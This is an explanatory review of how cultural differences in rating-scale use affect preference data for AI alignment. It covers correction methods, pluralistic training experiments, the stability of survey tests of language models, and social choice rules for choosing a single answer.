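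Some of these "styles" may be true answers. Many of the questions asked how often people use various skills at work and at home. Someone whose job involves no reading or arithmetic will truthfully answer "never" many times, which counts as extreme responding here. This could explain why less educated people appeared to have a more extreme style.

An extreme answer may also reflect confidence. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) draws on a 26-country study in which people who had learned more about national differences gave more extreme answers to questions about behavior, probably because they were surer of their answers.

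A developer needs to know whether a 4 from one group expresses the same judgment as a 5 from another. If it does, the developer needs to convert the ratings before comparing them, whether the habit behind the difference is a bias or a form of politeness. If the group that gave the 4 feels less strongly, converting it to a 5 would overstate their view. The discrepancies with consumer statistics suggest that some conversion is needed, but they don't show how much.

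### What comparisons solve

Asking which of two answers is better avoids much of this trouble. If a person's rating is $a + bj$, the difference between their ratings of two answers is

$$(a + b\,j_1) - (a + b\,j_2) = b\,(j_1 - j_2)$$

The shift $a$ cancels out. As long as $b$ is positive, the difference in ratings has the same sign as the difference in judgment, so the order of the two answers stays the same. The wide and narrow groups would make the same choice for every pair of the five answers. With X and Y, where they hold opposite views, the vote would split 50-50, as it should.

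The reference-group effect should also shrink, because an annotator judges both answers by the same local standard. Someone who finds both answers blunt can still choose the less blunt one.

AI judges also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), five language models scored summaries before and after the researchers replaced some of the names with fictional ones. All five gave the altered summaries lower scores, but some went from high to moderate and others from moderate to very low. The benchmark therefore tests only whether a model scores the original above the altered copy.

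### What comparisons leave behind

Rounding can erase preferences when a developer derives them from ratings. Suppose annotators who use a wide range of the scale give a moderately harmful answer a 3 and a very harmful one a 4. If half of the annotators who use a narrow range give both answers a 3, their preference is lost. Asking annotators directly which answer they prefer helps, but if the task includes an "about the same" button, they may still differ in how readily they use it.

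**Strength of preference.** A choice between "slightly better" and "clearly better" is a small rating scale, and people who avoid extremes will avoid "clearly". *FGD-Align* assigns a preference strength of 0.9 to "clearly better" and 0.7 to "slightly better", which correspond to score gaps of 2.20 and 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two annotators hold the same opinion but one says "clearly" and the other says "slightly", the first pushes the scores about 2.6 times as far apart. Restraint also affects studies of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging only if someone had more than a slight preference, which would make a restrained group of annotators look more united.

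Suppose annotators click the left-hand answer without thinking in 20% of comparisons and choose the better-liked answer in 70% of the rest. If the order is random, the better-liked answer wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of comparisons. Randomizing the order keeps the habit of clicking left from favoring either answer, but the result is still four points too low. Preferences will therefore seem weaker in countries where people click carelessly more often.

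Annotators may still have different ideas of a good answer, with one looking for comfort and another for information. Social desirability bias also remains, since an annotator who wants to look caring can choose the more caring answer.

Comparisons also don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. If both answers explain how to poison a neighbor, one is still ranked higher. A safety team usually needs to know whether an answer is acceptable at all, which requires a rating or a yes-or-no judgment. The quality thresholds that Fang and colleagues proposed for reward models are judgments of this kind, so collecting them from people in several countries would let response styles affect the data again.

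### Standardizing each person's ratings

The simplest correction subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{person's average}}{\text{person's standard deviation}}$$

The wide group's ratings of the five answers become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and so do the narrow group's averages. The correction works perfectly here because the groups actually agree about the answers.

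Suppose one annotator rates three comments 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 2 and 3. Standardizing each annotator's ratings makes the two sets identical. This is the right correction if the first annotator merely tends to choose high numbers. But if they find all three comments worse, perhaps because the comments mock their religion, standardizing removes the disagreement that the developer wanted to keep.

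The correction also assumes that everyone saw comparable items, so it doesn't suit PRISM, where people rated their own conversations.

Changing the questionnaire can reduce the need for corrections. Reversing half the questions ("Is this safe?" and "Is this harmful?") exposes acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, but people sometimes misread reversed questions. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research in which labeling every point on the scale reduced extreme responding but increased acquiescence. They recommend adding unrelated questions to measure response styles, at least five for each style. The extra questions add to the cost, and different methods of measuring acquiescence produce results that barely agree.

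### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description that everyone rates, so that researchers can see how each person uses the scale. Suppose all annotators rate a mild insult and a direct threat before they rate a new comment:

| | Mild insult | Direct threat | New comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Annotator 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Both place the new comment between the insult and the threat. The researcher records that position and ignores the difference between 4 and 3.

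*The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used ratings of 30 fictional people to estimate how often respondents chose extreme and neutral answers. Correcting for these habits changed how the countries ranked on conscientiousness.

The method requires two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real items. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of the quality being rated in each vignette.

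The first assumption is more plausible for annotation than for personality research, because the vignettes can be comments or answers like the real ones. The second is more doubtful. If the mild insult is about prayer, a believer may find it worse than an atheist does, and the correction will treat that difference in values as a difference in scale use. A developer needs vignettes that people in every country judge alike, but can't identify them from the ratings alone.

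### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, annotators see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Annotators used each method to judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were, and both methods collected the same number of responses. The researchers split each method's responses in half at random and checked whether the two halves ranked the terms in the same order. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases that contain a negation,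 such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When annotators rated a term a second time, they changed their rating in 37% of cases.

Best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many responses to match the ratings' best result. But each response involves reading four items and making two choices, so the saving in time is probably smaller. Comparing four long answers to a grieving user also takes longer than comparing four words. All the annotators were native English speakers from the United States, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method removes cultural differences in scale use.

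Community Alignment already shows annotators four answers and asks for the best one, which settles three of the six pairwise comparisons. Asking for the worst as well would settle two more without extra reading. The scores would still be relative, so a developer couldn't tell from them whether even the best answer is safe.

### Modeling how strict each rater is

A many-facet Rasch model keeps the rating scale and estimates each rater's scoring habit along with the items. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used one in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The corpus contains 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 American crowdworkers judged on ten questions ranging from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide.

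For each question, the model predicts how a rater chooses between one response and the next more hateful one:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{response } k)}{P(\text{response } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is how much hatefulness question $i$ requires, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach response $k$ from the one below. The rater's term $\alpha_j$ is called severity, but a high value means the rater demands more before calling something hateful.

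Suppose $\theta$ is 2, $\delta$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 1. A rater with $\alpha = 0$ has log-odds of 1, so they choose the more hateful of these two responses 73% of the time. A rater with $\alpha = 1.5$ has log-odds of −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time. The model therefore predicts that these two raters will often disagree. Kennedy and colleagues require each rater to interpret the questions consistently, but they don't require different raters to give the same answers.

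The sets of comments that raters judge have to overlap, as in a crossed design. Each rater judged 20 comments from the main collection and 6 from a shared reference set. Two raters with no comments in common could still be linked through others who shared comments with both. The resulting severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, so most of the variation in them reflects real differences between raters.

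This directly measures a rating habit in a safety-related task, but only among Americans. The model also has limits that matter more across cultures. Its response steps $\tau_k$ are the same for every rater, so it corrects for people who rate everything higher or lower but not for the difference between the wide and narrow groups. Giving each rater their own steps would fix that but would require many more ratings per person. The model gives each comment a single $\theta_n$, which assumes that raters agree on which comments are worse. If religious and secular raters order the comments differently, the basic model treats that as noise. If one group's threshold is lower for everything, $\alpha$ reflects the difference but can't be used to tell whether it comes from values or habit.

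### AI raters on the same scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from people, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models called content hateful more readily than the median human rater. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability.

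A single severity score hides differences between questions. Compared with their own overall tendency, the models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but generally less likely to rate a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. On those three questions, they also used the response scale in a disordered way, with some higher steps easier to reach than lower ones. The models still agreed closely with each other about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), so high agreement between raters doesn't prove that the scale is working.

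The researchers then let severity vary with the group a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant shift from the human-based scale. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Subtracting one severity value per model wouldn't correct these differences. The same method could test whether human raters in different countries have different thresholds for different targets.

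Question order also affected four of the nine models, which became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful responses when the list began with the question about genocide instead of the one about sentiment. Their odds of choosing those responses fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

AI raters don't reliably copy human response habits. People tend to agree with statements, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that puts this effect at roughly 10%. Braun asked five models classification questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes-or-no form. In English, all five leaned towards "no", and four still did when the question became "Do you disagree?", which reverses the meaning of "no". There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer who uses a model to simulate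 annotators in several languages should check its answering habits in each language.

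## Does training on preserved disagreement produce models that serve more people?

Better data about disagreement helps users only if it changes how the finished model answers them, and few experiments test whether it does. Community Alignment used an AI judge instead of people in its training comparison, most tests of distributional reward models evaluate only the reward model, and CARE mainly measured cultural knowledge.

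### Training on conflicting ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts were all about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told, for example, to answer like a believer in patriarchy.

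About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which is roughly the difference between 50% and 45% on a yes-or-no question. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five dimensions, so the study provides more evidence about social groups than about national cultures.

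The team then fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, varying one choice at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Reductions and gains below are relative to the same models before fine-tuning, pooled over all seven.

| What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the ratings | Women or men | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's ratings (p = 0.002) |
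| Who gave the ratings | Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings (p = 0.010) |
| Who gave the ratings | White or Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings (p = 0.001) |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | Toxicity reduction of 0.242 or 0.198 (p = 0.014) |
| Training algorithm | DPO or GRPO | Toxicity reduction of 0.159 or 0.020, emotional awareness gain of 0.084 or 0.029 |

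DPO is direct preference optimization. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained to favor those that score above the group's average. The DPO result in the last row comes from training for both goals at once. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction about a third smaller.

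For disagreement, the team compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings:

| Method | Toxicity reduction |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. But averaging, which also discards the disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating. This looks to me like evidence against majority voting in particular. When three people rate on a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the team broke ties at random. Majority voting then amounts to picking one rater, which would explain why majority voting and picking one rater scored so similarly. The model trained only on unanimous items had far less training data, because those items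 made up only about 15% of the total.

A less toxic model also isn't necessarily more pluralistic. GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of toxicity to every answer, and a chatbot that refused to discuss gender would probably be rated very low in toxicity. The participants never rated the trained models, so the study doesn't show whether any group preferred them.

GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on Black participants' ratings lower on emotional awareness than models trained on White participants' ratings. The training may have worked less well, or the models may have learned a different idea of emotional awareness from the one GPT-4o-mini used. Black raters could settle the question by judging both sets of models.

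Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer, but their data support only the narrower claim that discarding ratings weakened training with direct preference optimization (DPO). Even when every rating is kept, DPO fits a single ranking of answers, so training on conflicting views still produces one model.

### Turning survey answers into preferences

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses existing survey answers instead of recruiting annotators around the world. Its source, the Integrated Values Survey, combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The team kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped 18 about facts and personal habits. They sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the population on age, sex and education.

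For each person and question group, a language model received the person's background, the questions and the person's answers. It wrote five triplets, each with a question to a chatbot, a reply this person should prefer and a reply they should reject. A second step expanded the replies to the usual length of chatbot advice. In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it. The paper reports about 500,000 triplets, but 2,000 people × 41 groups × 5 triplets is 410,000.

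The survey respondents never saw the replies, so their "preferences" in the triplets are a language model's guesses. Someone who disapproves of strikes in a survey might well join one after two accidents at work. The model also had instructions to take sides and argue strongly, so a lukewarm survey answer and a passionate one can produce equally firm advice. If a respondent had no real opinion, the triplet still presents them as having a firm one.

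Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. This shows that the model followed the answers, but not that the respondents would have chosen the preferred replies.

The triplets preserved much of the broad pattern in the survey answers. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the triplets, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of views within each country also stayed about the same. But each respondent has their own scenarios, so the dataset has no shared items on which two people disagree.

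### How much of the gain is specific to a country?

The team used DPO to train separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on a different framework, GLOBE, which scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions using answers from over 17,300 middle managers. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini placed every response on a scale from 1 to 7, and the error was the average distance from the country's own scores.

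Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant. The survey answers themselves seem to help. With equal amounts of Indian training data, triplets based on the survey cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for triplets based on invented personas. The error fell less, by 6% to 7%, in two Qwen models trained for Brazil.

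India's error fell from 1.304 points to 0.943. The five countries' real profiles are 0.494 points apart on average, so the Indian model's error is still nearly twice the typical distance between two countries.

The five trained models are also very similar, on average 0.089 points apart, or 18% of the real spread. This limits how much the choice of country can have mattered. If India's model is about that far from Japan's, using Japan's model for India would raise the error by at most 0.089, while training lowered it by 0.361. At least three quarters of India's gain would then come from something the datasets share, perhaps just their firm and personal style of advice. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would test this.

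Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of this compression to the training method. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept up to 30% of the spread between countries. With either method, each country's model merges 100 people's views into one.

### The blind test in India, Brazil and Japan

The researchers also showed pairs of answers to 176 people, without telling them which model had written which. The evaluators picked the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose the PLURAL model:

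| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

Neither Brazilian result was significantly different from 50%, and nor was the overall result against Community Alignment.

This is better evidence than an AI judge's score, but the team chose the 36 prompts, out of 900, on which the two models' automated scores differed most. Evaluators might hardly notice a difference on ordinary prompts. The evaluators were also mostly young men in India and Brazil.

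An answer can be typical of India and still be wrong for the Indian who asked. *Whose Norms?* (2026) treats cultural and personal alignment as separate things to measure, which seems right. Evaluators also said which answer fitted their own values, but the paper omits those results on the grounds that the sample was too small to represent a population. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model trained to sound typically Japanese would serve this person worse.

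### What a majority-label test rewards

Suppose 100 people ask the grief question, and 60 of them would prefer the religious answer. Three chatbots could respond like this:

| Chatbot | Score on a majority-label test | Users who get the answer they prefer | Gap between its answers and the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the religious answer | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gives it to a random 60% of users | 60% | 52% | 0 |
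| Gives each user the answer they prefer | 60% | 100% | 0 |

The test counts the religious answer as correct for everybody, so the third chatbot is marked wrong whenever it gives a secular user the answer they want. As a result, it gets the same score as a chatbot that picks at random, even though it serves everyone.

The second chatbot reproduces the 60-40 split perfectly but satisfies fewer people than the first, because it often gives the religious answer to secular users and the secular answer to religious ones. Preserved disagreement helps individual users only if the model can get some information about them or write an answer that both groups accept.

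A similar penalty applies to reward models. On this item, a reward model that gives the religious answer a 60% chance of winning has an error of −log 0.6 = 0.51 against the majority label, while one that gives it 99% has an error of 0.01. Against the individual votes, their average errors are 0.67 and 1.85, so the first model has the lower error.

### Other ways to measure success

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found no consistent link between how well a model handles a language and how well it matches the values of the people who speak it. They asked models to imagine surveying 10 random people on a topic and scored the share of clear replies that were in favor. For example, seven replies in favor, one against and two unclear give a score of 7/8. They then checked whether topics with high scores also had high support in the real survey.

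The score is a rank correlation, which ignores the overall level of support, so a model that put support for everything 20 points too high would still get a perfect score. Most correlations between real countries are also between 0.7 and 0.95, so a high correlation with Denmark doesn't show that a model reflects Danish views in particular.

Other measures compare the whole distribution of answers, and they can give different results. Suppose everyone in a country answers 4 on a five-point scale, while one model always answers 5 and another always answers 1. Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the categories, so it is the same for both models. Wasserstein distance counts how far the answers would have to move to match the country's, so it is three times as large for the second model. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), having models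 reason before answering improved Jensen-Shannon distance more visibly than Wasserstein distance.

A model can also match the percentage of people who give each answer to a survey question and still get the relationships between answers wrong, for example by portraying all religious people as wanting obedient children. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that answers to different questions were more strongly linked in the four models it tested than they are in people.

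Average accuracy depends on whether each test item, person or country gets equal weight. *PALMs* (2026) trains one model per country on Community Alignment. One of its benchmarks has 1,169 American test items and only 59 Indian ones. American items would make up 56% of a pooled score across the five countries, so *PALMs* averages the countries' accuracies instead. The same choice arises with annotators, since a few prolific ones can dominate a pooled score.

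Models can be compared by how well they serve their worst-off group. Suppose one model satisfies 90% of a majority that makes up four fifths of users, and 40% of everyone else. Another satisfies 80% of the majority and 70% of the minority. The first has the better average, 80% compared with 78%, but the second is much better for the minority. The weakness of this measure is that if a developer tests many small groups, the lowest score will often be due to chance.

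### How stable are survey tests of models?

Many studies give the model a survey instead of involving people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much a survey's format affects a model's answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

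That benchmark is easier to exceed than it sounds. Country averages vary continuously, but one step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model that moved one step on a third of the questions would nearly reach the benchmark. Still, errors of that size are too large for a researcher who wants to tell whether a model is closer to Brazil or France.

Khan and colleagues tested an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model produced a ranking when they forced it to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose neutral every time.

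All five models are now old, but studies from 2026 find similar problems in some newer ones. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and varied the wording and tone of the instructions. Changing only the tone moved one small model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved another only 0.11. In 42% of model-question combinations, the noise was larger than the differences between models.

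The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better, with noise above that threshold on one question out of ten. This result may be too favorable, because the team couldn't measure the model's random variation. Its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from the reference in 25 of 29 rewordings.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *GYROval*. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Changing the topic or the model's role could shift scores by over 20% of the scale, as could changing the language or sampling temperature for some models. But the models stayed in much the same order, so a developer could say that one model is more secular than another, but not how secular either is.

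Even the stable order could partly reflect the position of the options, because the main run never swapped them. The option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could classify it automatically, so a model that favors second options would look secular in every condition. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but the team didn't record its size.

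*AuAu* (2026) tested models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, for authoritarian attitudes. Reversing the order of the answer options made little difference. When the models chose from a list, their scores in the two orders had a correlation of 0.93. But a different change to the prompt switched most of the models from disagreeing to agreeing.

The 2025 finding holds in modified form for models released up to early 2026. Option order seems to matter less for some newer models, but wording can still change their answers substantially. None of these studies covers models released in late 2026.

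The results are also relevant to PLURAL, whose test used open-ended answers. This avoids the problem of option order, but every model received the same instruction to provide a decision, so a model that would normally have set out both sides had to pick one. Repeating the test with several instructions would show how much of the 15.7% to 27.7% depends on that wording.

### Missing comparisons

Neither training experiment compares methods at an equal annotation budget. Ali and colleagues collected 5,475 toxicity ratings on 1,761 answers, about three per answer. For the same money, they could have collected one rating for each of 5,475 answers. Their one-rater condition doesn't test this, because it discards two of the three ratings collected for an answer.

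A second gap is the lack of a test in which each group judges every model. Women and men could both rate the model trained on women's feedback and the one trained on men's, without knowing which was which. If each group preferred its own model, there would be a reason to train separate models. If both preferred the same one, the developer could use that model for everyone. A control model trained on feedback from randomly chosen raters would show whether grouping raters by gender made a difference.

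Both experiments also used small models, and neither followed users over time. Each evaluator in the PLURAL study read ten pairs of answers. Someone might enjoy culturally familiar advice on first reading and find it patronizing after a month, particularly if their own values differ from their country's average.

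## What should a model do when people still disagree?

Even if a developer has a representative group of annotators, sound translations, and a reward model that predicts exactly how many people in each group prefer each answer, they still have to decide what the chatbot will write. If 55% of people prefer one answer, for example, the developer has to decide what the other 45% should get.

### One question, three kinds of answer

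A user writes, "My mother can't live alone anymore. What should I do?" Imagine that 55% of people would tell the user to take her in, 25% would suggest paying for help in her own home, and 20% would suggest a care home. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to handle such a split:

| Mode | What the chatbot does | Answer to this user |
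|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable views | Explains the case for each of the three options |
| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a stated perspective | If the user adds "we look after our own", gives advice on making room and sharing the work |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as the population would | Tells 55 of every 100 users to take her in, 25 to pay for help and 20 to find a care home |

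The first mode is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

The main danger of presenting every reasonable answer is false balance. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. By the second test, the claim that vaccines cause autism would be reasonable wherever enough people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues let developers add restrictions, and suggest that the model state how much support or certainty each view has. However, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift towards false balance when users sounded skeptical. A model trained to present every widely held view might behave differently.

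On questions of value, models more often leave views out. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 1,208 Americans write down their views on three questions each and rate how well answers from eight models represented those views. They grouped people who agreed with the same statements, and counted a group's view as covered if the group rated a model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models, all from early 2025 or before, each covered 35% to 41% of the views, and all eight together covered 69%.

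That score depends on how much a rare view counts. Participants expressed six views on the gun control question. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 33% if every view counted equally, but 66% if each view were weighted by the share of participants who held it.

Steerable pluralism can keep users from hearing views they don't share. If the chatbot always argues from the user's own beliefs, people who would never consider a care home won't hear why others do. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when they were given the user's beliefs. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* argues that personalization only changes the question, because someone still has to decide when to personalize. For example, it is useful to adapt a scientific explanation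 to a student's level but harmful to support a user's false belief.

Who states the perspective also matters. A user who mentions being Indian hasn't stated a view on care homes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model can change its answer in response to a group label without representing the group any better. They recommend including test questions on which the groups barely differ. If a model's answers to those questions change with the group label, the model is inventing a difference.

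Distributional pluralism is the worst of the three for safety. Suppose the mother has dementia, and the user asks whether she can safely stay alone overnight. If 10% of people think she can, the model will tell one user in ten that it's safe. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control.

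A model can also match the population as a whole while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50-50 split.

Ordinary alignment training seems to move models away from distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to survey questions with those of real respondents, before and after this training. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more benign explanation for a similar loss of variety in open-ended answers: trained models drop irrelevant content and write longer answers, each combining material that the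 original model would have spread over several answers. This can't explain the survey results, because a multiple-choice answer can express only one view.

When giving advice, the chatbot should probably default to setting out the options, then adapt to whatever the user volunteers. It can also ask what the mother wants, which may be more useful than any estimate of public opinion. Matching a population's answers makes sense mainly for simulating a survey.

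A developer who doesn't decide how a model should handle disagreement will still end up with one that favors some positions over others. *IssueBench* (2025) gave models neutrally worded writing requests on a wide range of issues, nearly all without a social consensus. Every model had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues.

### When there can be only one answer

Sometimes a developer can't offer a range. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a voice assistant may have time for only one suggestion. Suppose the assistant must give a single recommendation about the mother, and four are available. The table shows how much three groups of users value each one, from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

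| Recommendation | Expect families to provide care (55%) | Put the parent's independence first (25%) | Can't provide care themselves (20%) | Average share of votes won against the others | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take her in | 6 | 1 | 0 | 55% | 3.55 |
| Pay for help in her home | 5 | 6 | 1 | 68% | 4.45 |
| Find a care home | 3 | 5 | 10 | 37% | 4.90 |
| Ask her doctor for an assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 4.00 |

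Majority voting picks "take her in", which beats every other recommendation by 55 to 45. The Borda count, the rule behind standard reward models, picks paid help, which wins the most votes across all pairs. The care home has the highest average value. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks the doctor's assessment, because no group values it below 4, while at least one group values each of the others at 3 or less.

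In a jury of 12 with four seats per group, paid help would beat each alternative by 8 votes to 4. If the developer instead gave seven of the 12 seats to people who can't provide care, the jury would choose the care home. Choosing a jury therefore changes how much each group counts, but the jury still needs a voting rule.

Even if every group gets equal seats, the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody changes their mind. If the developer counted religious and secular supporters of family care as separate groups, they would together hold six of the 12 seats, and "take her in" would tie with every alternative.

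Each rule has a drawback. Majority voting gives 45% of users a recommendation they value at 1 or 0. The Borda count doesn't measure how desperately some users need a care home. Maximizing the average takes this into account, but the result depends on how highly those users value the care home, which nobody can measure well. If they valued it at 7 instead of 10, its average would drop to 4.30 and paid help would win. Protecting the worst-off group results in a recommendation that is nobody's favorite in this case.

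A developer can also choose a compromise between the average and the worst-off group. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. With $p_g$ for a group's share of the population and $u_g$ for the value it places on a recommendation, the score is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\sum_g p_g\, u_g^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, the lowest values count for more, until only the worst-off group matters. (At $\alpha = 1$ the exponent is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces the formula.) The care home still wins at $\alpha = 1$, with a score of 4.34 against 4.00 for the doctor's assessment, but at $\alpha = 2$ its score falls to 3.95 and the assessment wins. Preference data can't determine which $\alpha$ is right, because $\alpha$ expresses how much inequality the developer is willing to accept.

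These formulas also require a measure of how strongly people feel, which a single comparison doesn't record. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that penalizes inequality ranks the first answer higher. The time annotators take to choose may provide some of the missing information.

### What social choice theory proves

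Social choice theory is the study of how groups can reach decisions from their members' preferences. One of its oldest findings, named after the 18th-century philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, is that majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose the population divides into equal thirds:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take her in | Paid help | Care home |
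| 2 | Paid help | Care home | Take her in |
| 3 | Care home | Take her in | Paid help |

Two thirds of people prefer taking her in over paid help, two thirds prefer paid help over a care home, and two thirds prefer a care home over taking her in. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls the result startling: no procedure for turning people's preferences into one social ranking meets a short list of conditions. In the standard version, there are at least three options, and the procedure must produce a consistent ranking whatever preferences people have. It must also satisfy three requirements:

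- If everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can fail to give a consistent ranking because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but it breaks the requirement that the order of two answers depend only on how people rank those two. Adding paraphrases of a third answer can therefore change which of the two wins. Maximizing the average rating and protecting the worst-off avoid Arrow's theorem by using how much people care, which rankings don't record. Both methods therefore require comparing one person's rating of 10 with another's.

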